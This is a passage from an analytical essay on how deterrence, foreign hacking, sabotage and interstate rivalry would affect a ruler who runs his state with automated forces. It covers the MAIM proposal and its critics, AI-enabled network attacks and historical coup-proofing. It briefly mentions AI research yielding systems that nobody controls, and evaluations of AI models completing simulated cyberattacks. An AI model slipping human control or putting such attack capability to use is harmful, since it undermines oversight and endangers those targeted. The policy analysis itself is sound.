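However, the independence assumption favours the defender. A single flaw in the command system could stop all 50 launchers at once, and an attacker who knew of such a flaw would have much better odds than those in the table. Small arsenals are also far more vulnerable than large ones, so a new nuclear state is the most likely victim. A ruler who feared a disarming strike might set his forces to launch at the first warning, which would make accidental war more likely even if his fear were unjustified.

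Which side's nuclear deterrent weakens would depend on who is ahead in AI. On the earlier estimates, a regime cut off from chips could fall to a tenth of its starting position relative to its rivals within a few years. Its warheads might protect it less reliably as it fell behind. If the automated autocracy held the lead, its democratic rivals would have to worry about their own deterrents.

### Bargaining with a ruler who answers to nobody

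Leaders often bluff, so governments have to decide which threats to believe. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon suggested that a public threat is more believable if the leader would suffer at home for backing down, a penalty he called "audience costs". Many scholars thought this gave democracies an advantage, because voters can punish leaders who make empty threats.

Jessica Weeks challenged this in 2008, arguing that many autocrats also face an audience, made up of officers, party bosses or royal relatives. Such an audience matters only if it can act together against the leader and dislikes his backing down, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964, which they could plan because the secret police did not answer to him alone. Stalin's colleagues could not have done this. In personalist regimes the ruler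 controls the security services and every appointment, so the people around him can't unite against him and would probably fall with him.

Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. When one state threatened or used force, did its target respond with military action of its own? If targets believe a threat they should resist it less often. Allowing for relative power, alliances and other differences, she estimated these chances of resistance:

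- 27 per cent against democracies, single-party regimes and monarchies in which the whole family rules
- 37 per cent against military regimes
- 44 per cent against new democracies
- 48 per cent against personalist regimes

Weeks considered whether personalist regimes meet more resistance simply because their armies are weaker, since such rulers often weaken them to prevent coups, but her further tests gave little support to that explanation. In 2012, Downes and Sechser raised the more serious objection that many incidents in the dispute data, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, involve no real threat by one government against another. When they used Sechser's collection of explicit threats instead, democracies were no more successful than other states. They were testing the supposed advantage of democracies, but the same doubt applies to Weeks's measure of whose threats are believed.

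If Weeks is right, an automated autocrat would be an extreme personalist, more so than Stalin, who still needed policemen. With nobody at home able to punish him, he would lose less by giving way than most rulers do. Argentina's generals removed Leopoldo Galtieri as president within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982, while an automated autocrat could pull his forces out of a neighbouring country and tell his subjects whatever he liked about it. This is why the table of demands rates handing back a province as slightly less damaging for him. Pride and the fear of looking weak to foreign enemies would still give him some reason to resist.

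An automated autocrat's threats would be harder to believe, for the same reason. Other governments might assume that he was bluffing when he wasn't and stumble into a war. He could try to prevent this by programming his forces to retaliate automatically, so that he couldn't back down. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, but it kept the system secret, so Perimeter had little deterrent value. An automated autocrat could announce his version, but foreigners would have no way to check that he hadn't kept an override.

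Automation would do the most damage to an autocrat's ability to make credible promises to other states. A democratic leader who breaks a treaty may have to face courts, a legislature and voters, and even a party boss has to deal with the colleagues who negotiated it. A ruler without any of these constraints could agree to free prisoners or admit inspectors and change his mind the next morning. Other states would therefore need to hold something he values, such as money in a foreign account, or supply his chips on short licences that lapse if he cheats. He would also have reason to distrust them, since Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes.

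### Wars without casualties

Heavy losses have often turned armies against their rulers. The First World War broke the Russian army's loyalty to the tsar in 1917, and Prieur thinks this one event has misled people into expecting military defeats to cause revolutions. Serbia's Slobodan Milošević fell in October 2000, but that was more than a year after NATO's bombing ended, and the crowds came out because of a stolen election. In an automated autocracy even the Russian case could not recur, because no soldiers would come home from the front angry and armed. The ruler could lose a war abroad and stay safe at home, as long as he kept enough machines for the police.

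Democracies that intervene abroad worry about their own casualties. In October 1993, Somali militiamen killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that the troops would leave. In April 1994, extremists in Rwanda murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. The UN then cut its force from about 2,500 to a few hundred during the genocide. When NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, its pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, and none died in combat during the 78-day campaign.

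If democracies fail to stop massacres abroad mainly because they fear casualties, automation could make such interventions more common. A government could send robots instead of soldiers, and would not have to justify soldiers' deaths to their parents.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. The Iran war had killed seven American service members when ACLED compared it with the Venezuelan raid, a small number by historical standards, but Iran's retaliation had also done serious political damage to the United States and its allies. Voters notice higher fuel prices even when no soldiers die, and an automated autocracy with long-range drones and hackers could disrupt their lives much more. If wars became easier to wage, they would also become easier for governments with worse motives than rescue, and the ruler's neighbours, or the ruler himself, might be the first to take advantage.

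### Who would go to war for another country's people

A government able to defeat an automated autocracy would still need a reason to try. In June 2025, the United States and Israel had far more military power than Iran but had different aims, according to an analysis from the University of Denver. Israel wanted to destabilise the regime, whereas Trump bombed the nuclear sites and immediately called for a ceasefire.

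Some armies have stopped mass killing in another country. India invaded East Pakistan in December 1971, while the Pakistani army was killing civilians there, and Bangladesh became independent. In 1979, Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge out of most of Cambodia, and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin. Each invader had its own reasons for going to war. India had taken in millions of refugees and wanted to weaken Pakistan, while the Khmer Rouge and Amin had attacked Vietnam and Tanzania first.

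Western governments intervened more often for humanitarian reasons in the 1990s, when Russia was too weak to stop them. American, British and French aircraft protected the Kurds of northern Iraq from 1991, and NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011. Saving lives was probably a real motive each time, though NATO's members also worried about refugees and the alliance's reputation. Every target was weak, and none had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to fight for it.

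Nobody invaded Rwanda to stop the genocide, in which killers armed mostly with machetes and rifles murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. A few thousand well-equipped troops might have saved many people. No government has seriously considered fighting China over Xinjiang or North Korea over its prison camps. In 2005 all members of the United Nations accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and other mass atrocities, but they left military action to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

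Iran's protesters came closer than most to getting outside help. In January 2026 Trump repeatedly threatened to strike Iran while demonstrators were in the streets (Fortune, 2026). The large strikes came on 28 February, weeks after the massacres of protesters. By then only Trump still spoke of liberating Iranians. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was describing the war as pre-emptive, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave its main aims as destroying Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and weakening its navy, according to Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026).

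Foreign states would be unlikely to intervene to rescue the people of an automated autocracy. It would have a strong army and quite possibly nuclear weapons, and its ruler could offer other states trade or military bases in return for leaving him alone. Its neighbours would have a reason to fight if it attacked them or if more refugees arrived than they could handle, but a careful ruler would avoid both by not attacking and by closing his borders.

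The autocrat could also hold his own population hostage. After NATO began bombing in 1999, Serbian forces drove about 850,000 people out of Kosovo in under three months. The expulsions took thousands of soldiers and policemen and stopped when Milošević gave in. Machines could do the same faster, and the autocrat would lose nothing he needed. A government considering intervention would have to judge whether its troops could reach the people before he carried out the threat.

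## Foreign hacking and sabotage of automated forces

An automated police force would not refuse orders, but a foreign hacker might be able to block them. To stop a police force of 10,000 people, a regime's opponents have to win over officers one by one or persuade the few generals who command them. Ten thousand police robots might run the same software, take updates over the same network and rely on the same supplier, so a single flaw could let a foreign state monitor, deceive or disable all of them at once. Automation would remove most of the people whom foreign governments now try to influence, but it would also give foreign hackers far more to attack.

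In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although Microsoft estimated that the fault had hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

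A state that wanted to cause such a failure would need access through a network, a supplier or an insider. It would have to know the machines well enough to predict how a change would affect them. It would also have to keep that access hidden, perhaps for years, because the ruler's engineers would fix any vulnerability they found. If it wanted more than a brief stoppage, it would need somebody ready to act while the machines were down.

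AI is making the first two easier. In early 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the same budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. By July, as described earlier, the strongest closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven out of ten attempts.

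The institute's second simulation was of an industrial control system, which is closer to what a robot police force would run. The newest models tested completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average, but they are now several generations old, so the score is poor evidence about current models. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to catch the intruder. A regime could use the same kind of AI to find and repair its own flaws, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

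### What a defence would cost the ruler

| Defence | What it protects against | What it costs a ruler who wants few people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the machines off from outside networks | Intrusion from a distance | Slower updates, and trusted staff to carry software and data in and out |
| Running several different systems | One flaw that stops everything | A separate team of engineers for each system |
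| Keeping human officers in reserve | Collapse when the machines stop | A payroll, and armed people who might refuse to shoot |
| Letting AI watch for intruders and make repairs | Attacks too fast for human staff | One more system on which all the others depend |

Russia seems to have tried the first of these. After the killing of Khamenei, Russian security services switched off part of a camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his inner circle, according to Bereziuk's *FT*, which summarizes a Financial Times report with two sources. The system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch ordinary Muscovites. It came back on only after engineers had tested it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet.

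Ksenia Ermoshina, a researcher on surveillance technology, says in Večernji list's *Neobična praksa* that disconnecting cameras is the only way to secure them completely, but that this makes them useless because guards need live pictures of who enters and leaves the Kremlin. A closed network with its own cables could carry live pictures, but somebody would have to build and maintain it, and one disloyal insider could still open it. A ruler with few helpers has fewer potential traitors, but each can do more damage.

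Using a variety of systems has a less obvious drawback. Suppose an intruder has a 30 per cent chance each year of breaking into any one system, and breaking into one does not help with the others.

| Number of different systems | Intruder gets into at least one | Intruder gets into all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

With five systems, the ruler is almost safe from a total shutdown but much more likely to be spied on through at least one of them. In practice, the chances of each one being hacked would not be independent, because the systems might share chips, software or an open-weight AI model.

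Human reserves work, as Ukraine found in December 2015, when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Ukraine blamed Russia. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. A ruler who wanted the same backup for automated police would have to keep human officers trained and paid. If the machines failed, those officers would be his only force until the repairs were done. He would depend on their obedience as much as Hasina depended on her army's, so the domestic check on his power would return during that time.

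### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 2 March 2026, two days after Khamenei's death, the Financial Times reported that Israel had for years been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had been sending their images to servers in Israel. The report relied on "two people familiar with the matter", according to The News International (2026). Three weeks later the Associated Press published a similar account, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026). It cited two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. Only the person who had been briefed said that Israel had access to almost all the cameras. The two reports may share sources. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press.

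There is firmer evidence that outsiders had gained access to Iranian cameras. In 2021 an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran and published gigabytes of material. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the Iranian parliament, said publicly that the cameras at Tehran's intersections were in Israel's hands.

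The cameras' contribution to the killing is less certain. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that their services had been watching the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the past year. An Israeli source quoted by ABC15 described the cameras as one part of a system that also drew on human informants and intercepted signals. Berman reports in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the CIA had its own human intelligence on Khamenei. Officials may also have reason to overstate the cameras' role to protect informants.

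Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in its capital in response to protests, and it uses facial recognition on the subway to catch women without headscarves. Conor Healy of IPVM, a publication that covers surveillance technology, told the Associated Press that systems built to make rulers unassailable may make them most visible to their killers. Using these systems to target a ruler is a rare form of foreign pressure that reaches the ruler directly, without any officer or official having to change sides.

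An automated autocrat would have more sensors around him, but he might also be harder to find. Israel reportedly worked out where senior Iranians' bodyguards lived and how they travelled to work, and it struck when Khamenei was meeting his lieutenants. A ruler with few guards and no winning coalition would give a foreign state fewer people to track and fewer meetings to strike.

Sanctions had made the intruders' work easier. Iran has trouble buying up-to-date hardware and software, so it uses older systems and pirated copies of Windows, which are easier to attack. An embargo might therefore help hackers get into an automated police force even if it did little direct damage.

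### Stuxnet

Unlike the Tehran intruders, who watched, the computer program Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It reached the plant even though the plant had no connection to the internet, and it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran's engineers struggled to detect it. The United States and Israel are widely believed to be behind it, though neither has admitted it.

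The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from international inspectors' reports that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them within months, and the plant produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. American officials have claimed that the operation delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the inspection data did not support a long delay, and that Iran may even have gained by learning where it was vulnerable.

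An attack on the scale of Stuxnet would not bring down an automated autocracy, because a police force that lost a ninth of its robots for a few months could carry on. Stuxnet's effect was small partly because slow damage is easier to hide, whereas an attack that stopped every machine at once would be obvious within minutes. However, an automated state might take longer than one with human police to notice that its instruments were wrong, because human officers can telephone headquarters when the screen doesn't match what they see on the street.

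### Why an intruder might leave the machines running

Suppose a foreign state has hacked a regime's police system, and the intelligence it gathers there is worth 2 units a month to it. If the regime has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the access will last 20 months on average and be worth about 40 units. Switching the system off would reveal the intrusion and end the access, so the foreign state should do this only when the stoppage is worth more than 40 units to it. The stoppage might be worth 100 units during a war with the regime but only 10 during an uprising, however much it was worth to the protesters.

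Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* recounts that Hamas watched Israeli patrols through hacked cameras before its attack in October 2023, and that Russia has also spied through hacked cameras in Ukraine. Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) reports that Iran tapped private cameras in Israel in June 2025 to see where its missiles had landed. If reports that Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras are right, it had access in January 2026, while Iranian forces were killing thousands of protesters. No public account describes Israel using that access to hinder them. It may not have been able to, since traffic cameras give no control over armed men.

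An intruder could also try to control the machines. A foreign government that secretly commanded the police could blackmail the ruler or replace him with someone obedient, and would have little reason to dismantle a force that served it.

Hacking also does not work well as a threat. A foreign state could warn a ruler that it would disable his automated police if he shot protesters, but he would want proof, and the proof would show his engineers what to repair. If he only suspected that someone had a way in, he might behave more cautiously, but he might instead add human guards or round up opponents before the machines could fail.

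Exiles and activists have other priorities, such as exposing abuse. The group that leaked the Evin footage gave outsiders evidence that is hard to get when cameras deter people from protesting. If AI makes hacking cheaper, groups like this could do more of it without a government's help.

A successful shutdown would not by itself free the population, because hacked robots go back to work once engineers repair them, whereas Bangladesh's generals kept to their refusal. If repairs take ten days, a well-organised opposition might seize the government in that time, and a foreign army already at the border might not have to destroy the robots one by one. But a population that had lived for twenty years without any independent organisations would probably still be working out whom to trust when the repairs were finished.

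In a fully automated country, the machines that make up the security forces might also deliver food and run the water supply. An attack on all of them would hurt ordinary people first, because the ruler would have stockpiles. He could build the police and the water system on the same software so that nobody could stop one without stopping the other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Foreign states could also attack an AI project before it gave a regime decisive power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance in this way. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025),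 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later restated the argument and answered critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could develop new weapons very fast and might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would never use this power against them.
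3. The likeliest way to get there is for AI systems to do all the research on their successors. This could open a large lead quickly, or produce systems that nobody controls, and either would threaten other states.
4. The projects are easy to attack. They need huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a few factories make the chips.
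5. Rivals will therefore spy on a threatening project and, if necessary, sabotage it.
6. A state that expects this will hold back.

To keep this from turning into war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree on what each step of escalation means, from espionage through covert sabotage to open attacks. It also recommends verification, and possibly switches that would let several states jointly halt a project. It further recommends keeping large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes, since deterrence requires governments that respond rationally to threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default without any agreement, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

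#### Would a rival see it coming?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether rivals could reliably detect each other's progress in AI. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms leave no such physical evidence. The low cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also happen within days, or in several laboratories at once. The essay adds that China's closed system makes its laboratories harder to penetrate than Western ones, and an automated autocracy would have even fewer people for foreign intelligence services to recruit.

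False alarms could be as dangerous as missed warnings. Suppose 5 per cent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. For every hundred projects, it would raise 14 alarms, of which nine or ten would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also say that in most projections the final stage lasts months to years, which would leave time to act. Verification could improve visibility, though the AI tools proposed for monitoring dispersed projects did not exist when AI Frontiers published its criticism.

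#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Analysts at RAND object that halting a project costs a state about the same as having it sabotaged, since the state ends up without superintelligence either way. It may as well try. But trying also costs money. A state should go ahead only if

(1 − m) × V > c

where m is the chance that rivals stop the project, V is what success would be worth and c is the cost of the attempt. If V is 100 and c is 20, rivals need an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. A ruler who thought that success would let his family govern the world for centuries might put V at 1,000, and then they would need 98 per cent.

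Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would help even against a state that pressed on. It would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. That precedent is discouraging for deterrence, because Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and its enemies later resorted to bombing.

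*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence, which include a clear line that a project must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as that line. They note that threats can work even when their exact limits are vague, as American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack seem to have done.

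#### Hardening and escalation

A state could protect its projects by spreading them out, guarding them better and building spare capacity. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that in the near term this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. They also want states to avoid protective measures that rivals could see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite, which is to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less. They assume that a lead in AI would not become decisive so quickly that rivals had to strike first. If it did, protecting the leader's data centres might frighten rivals into attacking earlier. Resilience would help democracies survive an autocrat's sabotage, but an autocrat could adopt the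 same measures.

Sabotage could also lead to war by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that somebody always fails to understand this. The paper predicts that any such arrangement would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Each side might also strike first because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the danger is real but blame the race itself, and think agreed steps and regular talks would reduce the danger.

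If MAIM worked, it would mainly protect governments from one another. Its threats are aimed at giant projects that could upset the balance of power, but by the earlier estimate, a few hundred chips could be enough to read a small country's messages. Rivals could therefore stop a regime from gaining superintelligence without weakening its police. *Against racing to AGI* also considers whether MAIM would concentrate power and so help a small group take over with AI. If a government moved its AI research into a few secret, heavily guarded sites to protect it from sabotage, fewer people would be able to see or object to what its leaders did with it.

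## Whether rivalry between states forces rulers to treat their people better

Mutual threats of sabotage would do little for ordinary people, but older rivalries between states did help some. Kings who wanted to fight their neighbours needed money and soldiers, and often had to grant rights to get them. A ruler with machines could fight without granting rights in return.

### Taxes and soldiers in return for rights

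The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war led rulers to bargain with their subjects. In early modern Europe, a state that could not match its neighbours' armies risked losing territory or disappearing. To pay for armies, rulers needed tax collectors, censuses and officials in every province. Subjects resisted by hiding their wealth, rioting or rebelling. Rulers crushed many of these revolts, but people paid more willingly if they got something back, such as a parliament's right to approve taxes or, much later, pensions.

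In 1628 Charles I of England was at war with Spain and France and short of money. Parliament granted him taxes, and he accepted its Petition of Right, which said that he could not tax without its consent or imprison people without giving a reason. He then made peace with both countries and ruled for eleven years without calling Parliament. In 1640 a Scottish army in revolt against his religious policy occupied the north of England, and he had to summon Parliament again to pay for the war.

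War didn't always help ordinary people. In 1653 Frederick William of Brandenburg, the German state that grew into Prussia, got money for an army from his nobles by confirming their power over the peasants. He later used the army to collect taxes without the nobles' consent. Those who gained from such bargains had something the ruler needed and could refuse to provide it. Peasants had little such bargaining power until rulers wanted armies of millions.

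### Mass armies and the vote

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 years of war, counting each country's years separately. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms stayed below 2 per cent for three centuries, then doubled to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

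One explanation for the rise of mass armies is the railway. Armies used to feed themselves from the land they marched through, so an army of a million would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, armies were larger by about two million men on average, allowing for lasting differences between countries. Every extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. The French Revolution, which many historians regard as the birth of the mass army, made no clear difference to army size.

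States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, rather than railways leading states to raise large armies. Onorato and colleagues answer that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised railways built fewer new lines than private ones. But leaving out both world wars changes their results.

After 1970, once states could deliver explosives accurately from far away, great powers put about two percentage points less of their population under arms, returning to roughly the level before railways. Great powers have fought few wars since then, so this estimate is less certain than the one for 1859. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would ruin their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe.

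The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, which encouraged governments to extend political rights, and that tanks and aircraft later weakened this pressure (summarised in Hariri and Wingender, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*). The idea that those who fight gain a claim to govern is ancient. An Athenian pamphlet from the fifth century BC grudgingly accepts that poor citizens should have power because they row the city's warships.

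Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms than other great powers, after adjusting for wealth and population. They tested whether rights help a state raise soldiers, and their figures can't show whether raising soldiers leads to rights. To give some idea of that, the table compares the study's dates for universal conscription, meaning that rich men could no longer buy their way out, with the years when nearly all men could vote for a national parliament.

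| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men | Wait for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 | 54 years |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 years |
| France | 1905 | 1848 | None, the vote came first |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 years |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |

Four of the seven governments drafted men for about two generations before letting them vote, and in Russia it took a revolution. Conscription alone evidently didn't force rulers to share power. The wording of some laws is better evidence for Andreski. Italy's 1912 law gave illiterate men the vote at 21 if they had done military service and at 30 otherwise. In 1918 Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 19 for men who had served in the war, and it took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five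 years. After Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and parliament extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909.

A more serious objection is that rights survived the end of mass armies. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and did not take away anyone's vote. In 1974 Portuguese officers, tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, overthrew their country's dictatorship, and over the next 25 years the number of democracies more than doubled. So if rulers once granted rights in return for soldiers, they did not withdraw those rights when they needed fewer soldiers. This may be partly because established institutions are hard to remove. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and an automated autocracy would not.

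Some early modern states avoided the bargain by hiring foreign soldiers. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers came from abroad, and in several battles late in the Thirty Years War more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. Small countries with enough money could field armies as large as those of their much bigger neighbours. An automated army would free a ruler from bargaining with his subjects in much the same way, and he would not have to pay it wages.

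### Rulers who fear progress

Foreign rivals have also pushed rulers to accept inventions and reforms they would have preferred to keep out. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that a ruler may refuse changes that would make his country richer, even though he could tax the gains, because they can strengthen people who might replace him. According to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, officials in Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". By 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was almost six times Austria-Hungary's and eight times Russia's.

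In their model, citizens produce everything and the ruler takes a fixed share in tax. An innovation multiplies output by α (alpha), a number above 1. The ruler decides whether to allow it, and citizens then decide whether to replace him, at a cost that varies at random. His entrenchment, μ (mu), makes him more expensive to replace. A second number, γ (gamma), measures how much extra protection he keeps if nothing changes. His chance of staying in power is

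½ + μ

if he allows the innovation, and

½ + γμ − (α − 1)

if he blocks it, with results above 1 counting as certainty. The subtraction is there because citizens have more reason to remove a ruler who is holding back something useful. He allows the innovation when

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

and the α on the left appears because he would be taxing a richer country.

Suppose an innovation raises output by 10 per cent, so α is 1.1, and γ is 3. Suppose also that a country threatened by a foreign enemy has a 50 per cent chance of escaping invasion if its ruler blocks the innovation and a 55 per cent chance if he allows it, because a richer country can defend itself better.

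| How entrenched he is (μ) | Stays in power if he innovates | Stays in power if he blocks | Choice without an enemy | Choice with an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Innovates | Innovates |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | Blocks | Innovates |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | Blocks | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Innovates | Innovates |

The percentages leave out the risk of invasion. In the second row, innovation is worth 1.1 × 0.60 = 0.66 to the ruler and blocking is worth 0.70, so he blocks. With the risk of invasion included, innovation is worth 0.66 × 0.55 = 0.363 and blocking is worth 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, so he innovates.

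Rulers who could easily lose power innovate to please their people, and those who can't lose it innovate because they profit from it. Only rulers in between block innovation, and a foreign threat can lead some of them to allow it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Russia after it lost the Crimean War in 1856, and in Japan after American warships forced it to open its ports, though they call their reading of the history speculative.

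In Russia the pressure did reach ordinary people. Serfs who served in the army became free, so Russia could not train a large reserve of short-service soldiers without freeing huge numbers of serfs. Tsar Alexander II abolished serfdom in 1861 and introduced universal conscription in 1874. Historians disagree about how much the Crimean War influenced his decision to free the serfs, but he had clear military reasons for it. Industry also brought the urban unrest that earlier tsars had feared, which led to the revolution of 1905.

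An automated autocrat would be in the table's bottom row. Nobody could replace him, so he would welcome any technology that made him richer, with or without an enemy, and rivalry would lose its one effect on domestic policy in the model. His subjects also might not gain from progress. In the model they produce all the output, and the ruler can't raise taxes beyond a certain point because they would hide their work from him. That limit wouldn't apply to output from his own machines.

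Acemoglu and Robinson also consider education. A skilled workforce raises the gains from industry, which gives a ruler a reason to allow it, but educated people can organise against him more easily. A ruler with machines would neither benefit from educating his people nor have reason to fear it.

The model also applies before a ruler has fully automated the state. At that stage he might want to block AI itself, because it could make the head of an AI company or a few engineers powerful enough to replace him. A strong foreign enemy would make blocking AI more dangerous, so rivalry could push an insecure dictator to adopt the technology that later frees him from needing his people. Nuclear weapons would reduce this pressure, since they make invasion much less likely.

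### Armies that can fight and armies that obey

A dictator with dangerous neighbours needs a strong army, but a strong army could depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a stronger foreign enemy makes a coup less attractive, because officers who seize power must then defeat that enemy themselves. They reject the usual conclusion that foreign threats make coups more likely by forcing rulers to arm their generals.

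A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a coup succeeds 60 per cent of the time and ruling the country is worth 100 to the officers, while their present careers are worth 50. In peacetime a coup is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, more than their careers, so they attempt it. Now suppose an enemy is at the border. A loyal army has an 80 per cent chance of holding it off, but an army divided by a coup has a 50 per cent chance. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, and a coup is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, so the officers stay loyal. McMahon and Slantchev cite research by Varun Piplani and Caitlin Talmadge that found coups less likely during wars.

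Many dictators have feared their officers and tried to prevent coups by weakening the army, a practice known as coup-proofing. They promote loyal officers over able ones, limit training, split up the command, and keep units from talking to one another. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) compares how such armies fought in the Vietnam War and the Iran–Iraq War. South Vietnam had American money, weapons and advisers, but most of its units fought badly. Its 1st Division, an exception that Talmadge examines closely, had better commanders and training and fought much better with similar equipment.

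Iraq had more and better weapons than Iran, but for years its army used them poorly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, Saddam Hussein let capable officers run the war, promoted on merit and allowed serious training for his best units. In April 1988 these units retook Faw in about a day and a half. After the war, when the foreign danger had passed, he tightened his control over the officers again.

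A foreign enemy forced Saddam to depend more on his generals, but it did not make him treat his people better. In 1988 his forces killed at least 50,000 Iraqi Kurds, some of them with chemical weapons. Generals strong enough to limit a ruler may use their influence only for themselves.

Rulers can also solve the dilemma by sharing power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels tend to last unusually long. During a long war, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority, and after years of fighting together, leaders and commanders have reason to trust a deal to share power. Sharing power makes the ruler safer, but he has to give up some control.

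If a ruler could rely on his machines to obey, he could make them as strong as he liked, choose the best tactics and train the whole force together without worrying that it would turn on him. He wouldn't need to share power with generals or promote incompetent friends. Dictatorships would lose a weakness that has often helped their enemies, and foreign pressure would no longer force rulers to depend on capable officers.

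A ruler with an automated army might still face a form of this dilemma. If he worried about a disloyal engineer or a foreign hacker, he might insist on approving every large movement himself, or divide his robots into separate forces that can't communicate with each other. Such precautions would probably make the army fight worse, much as similar ones did with Iraq's human army.

### What threats have done to people since 1960

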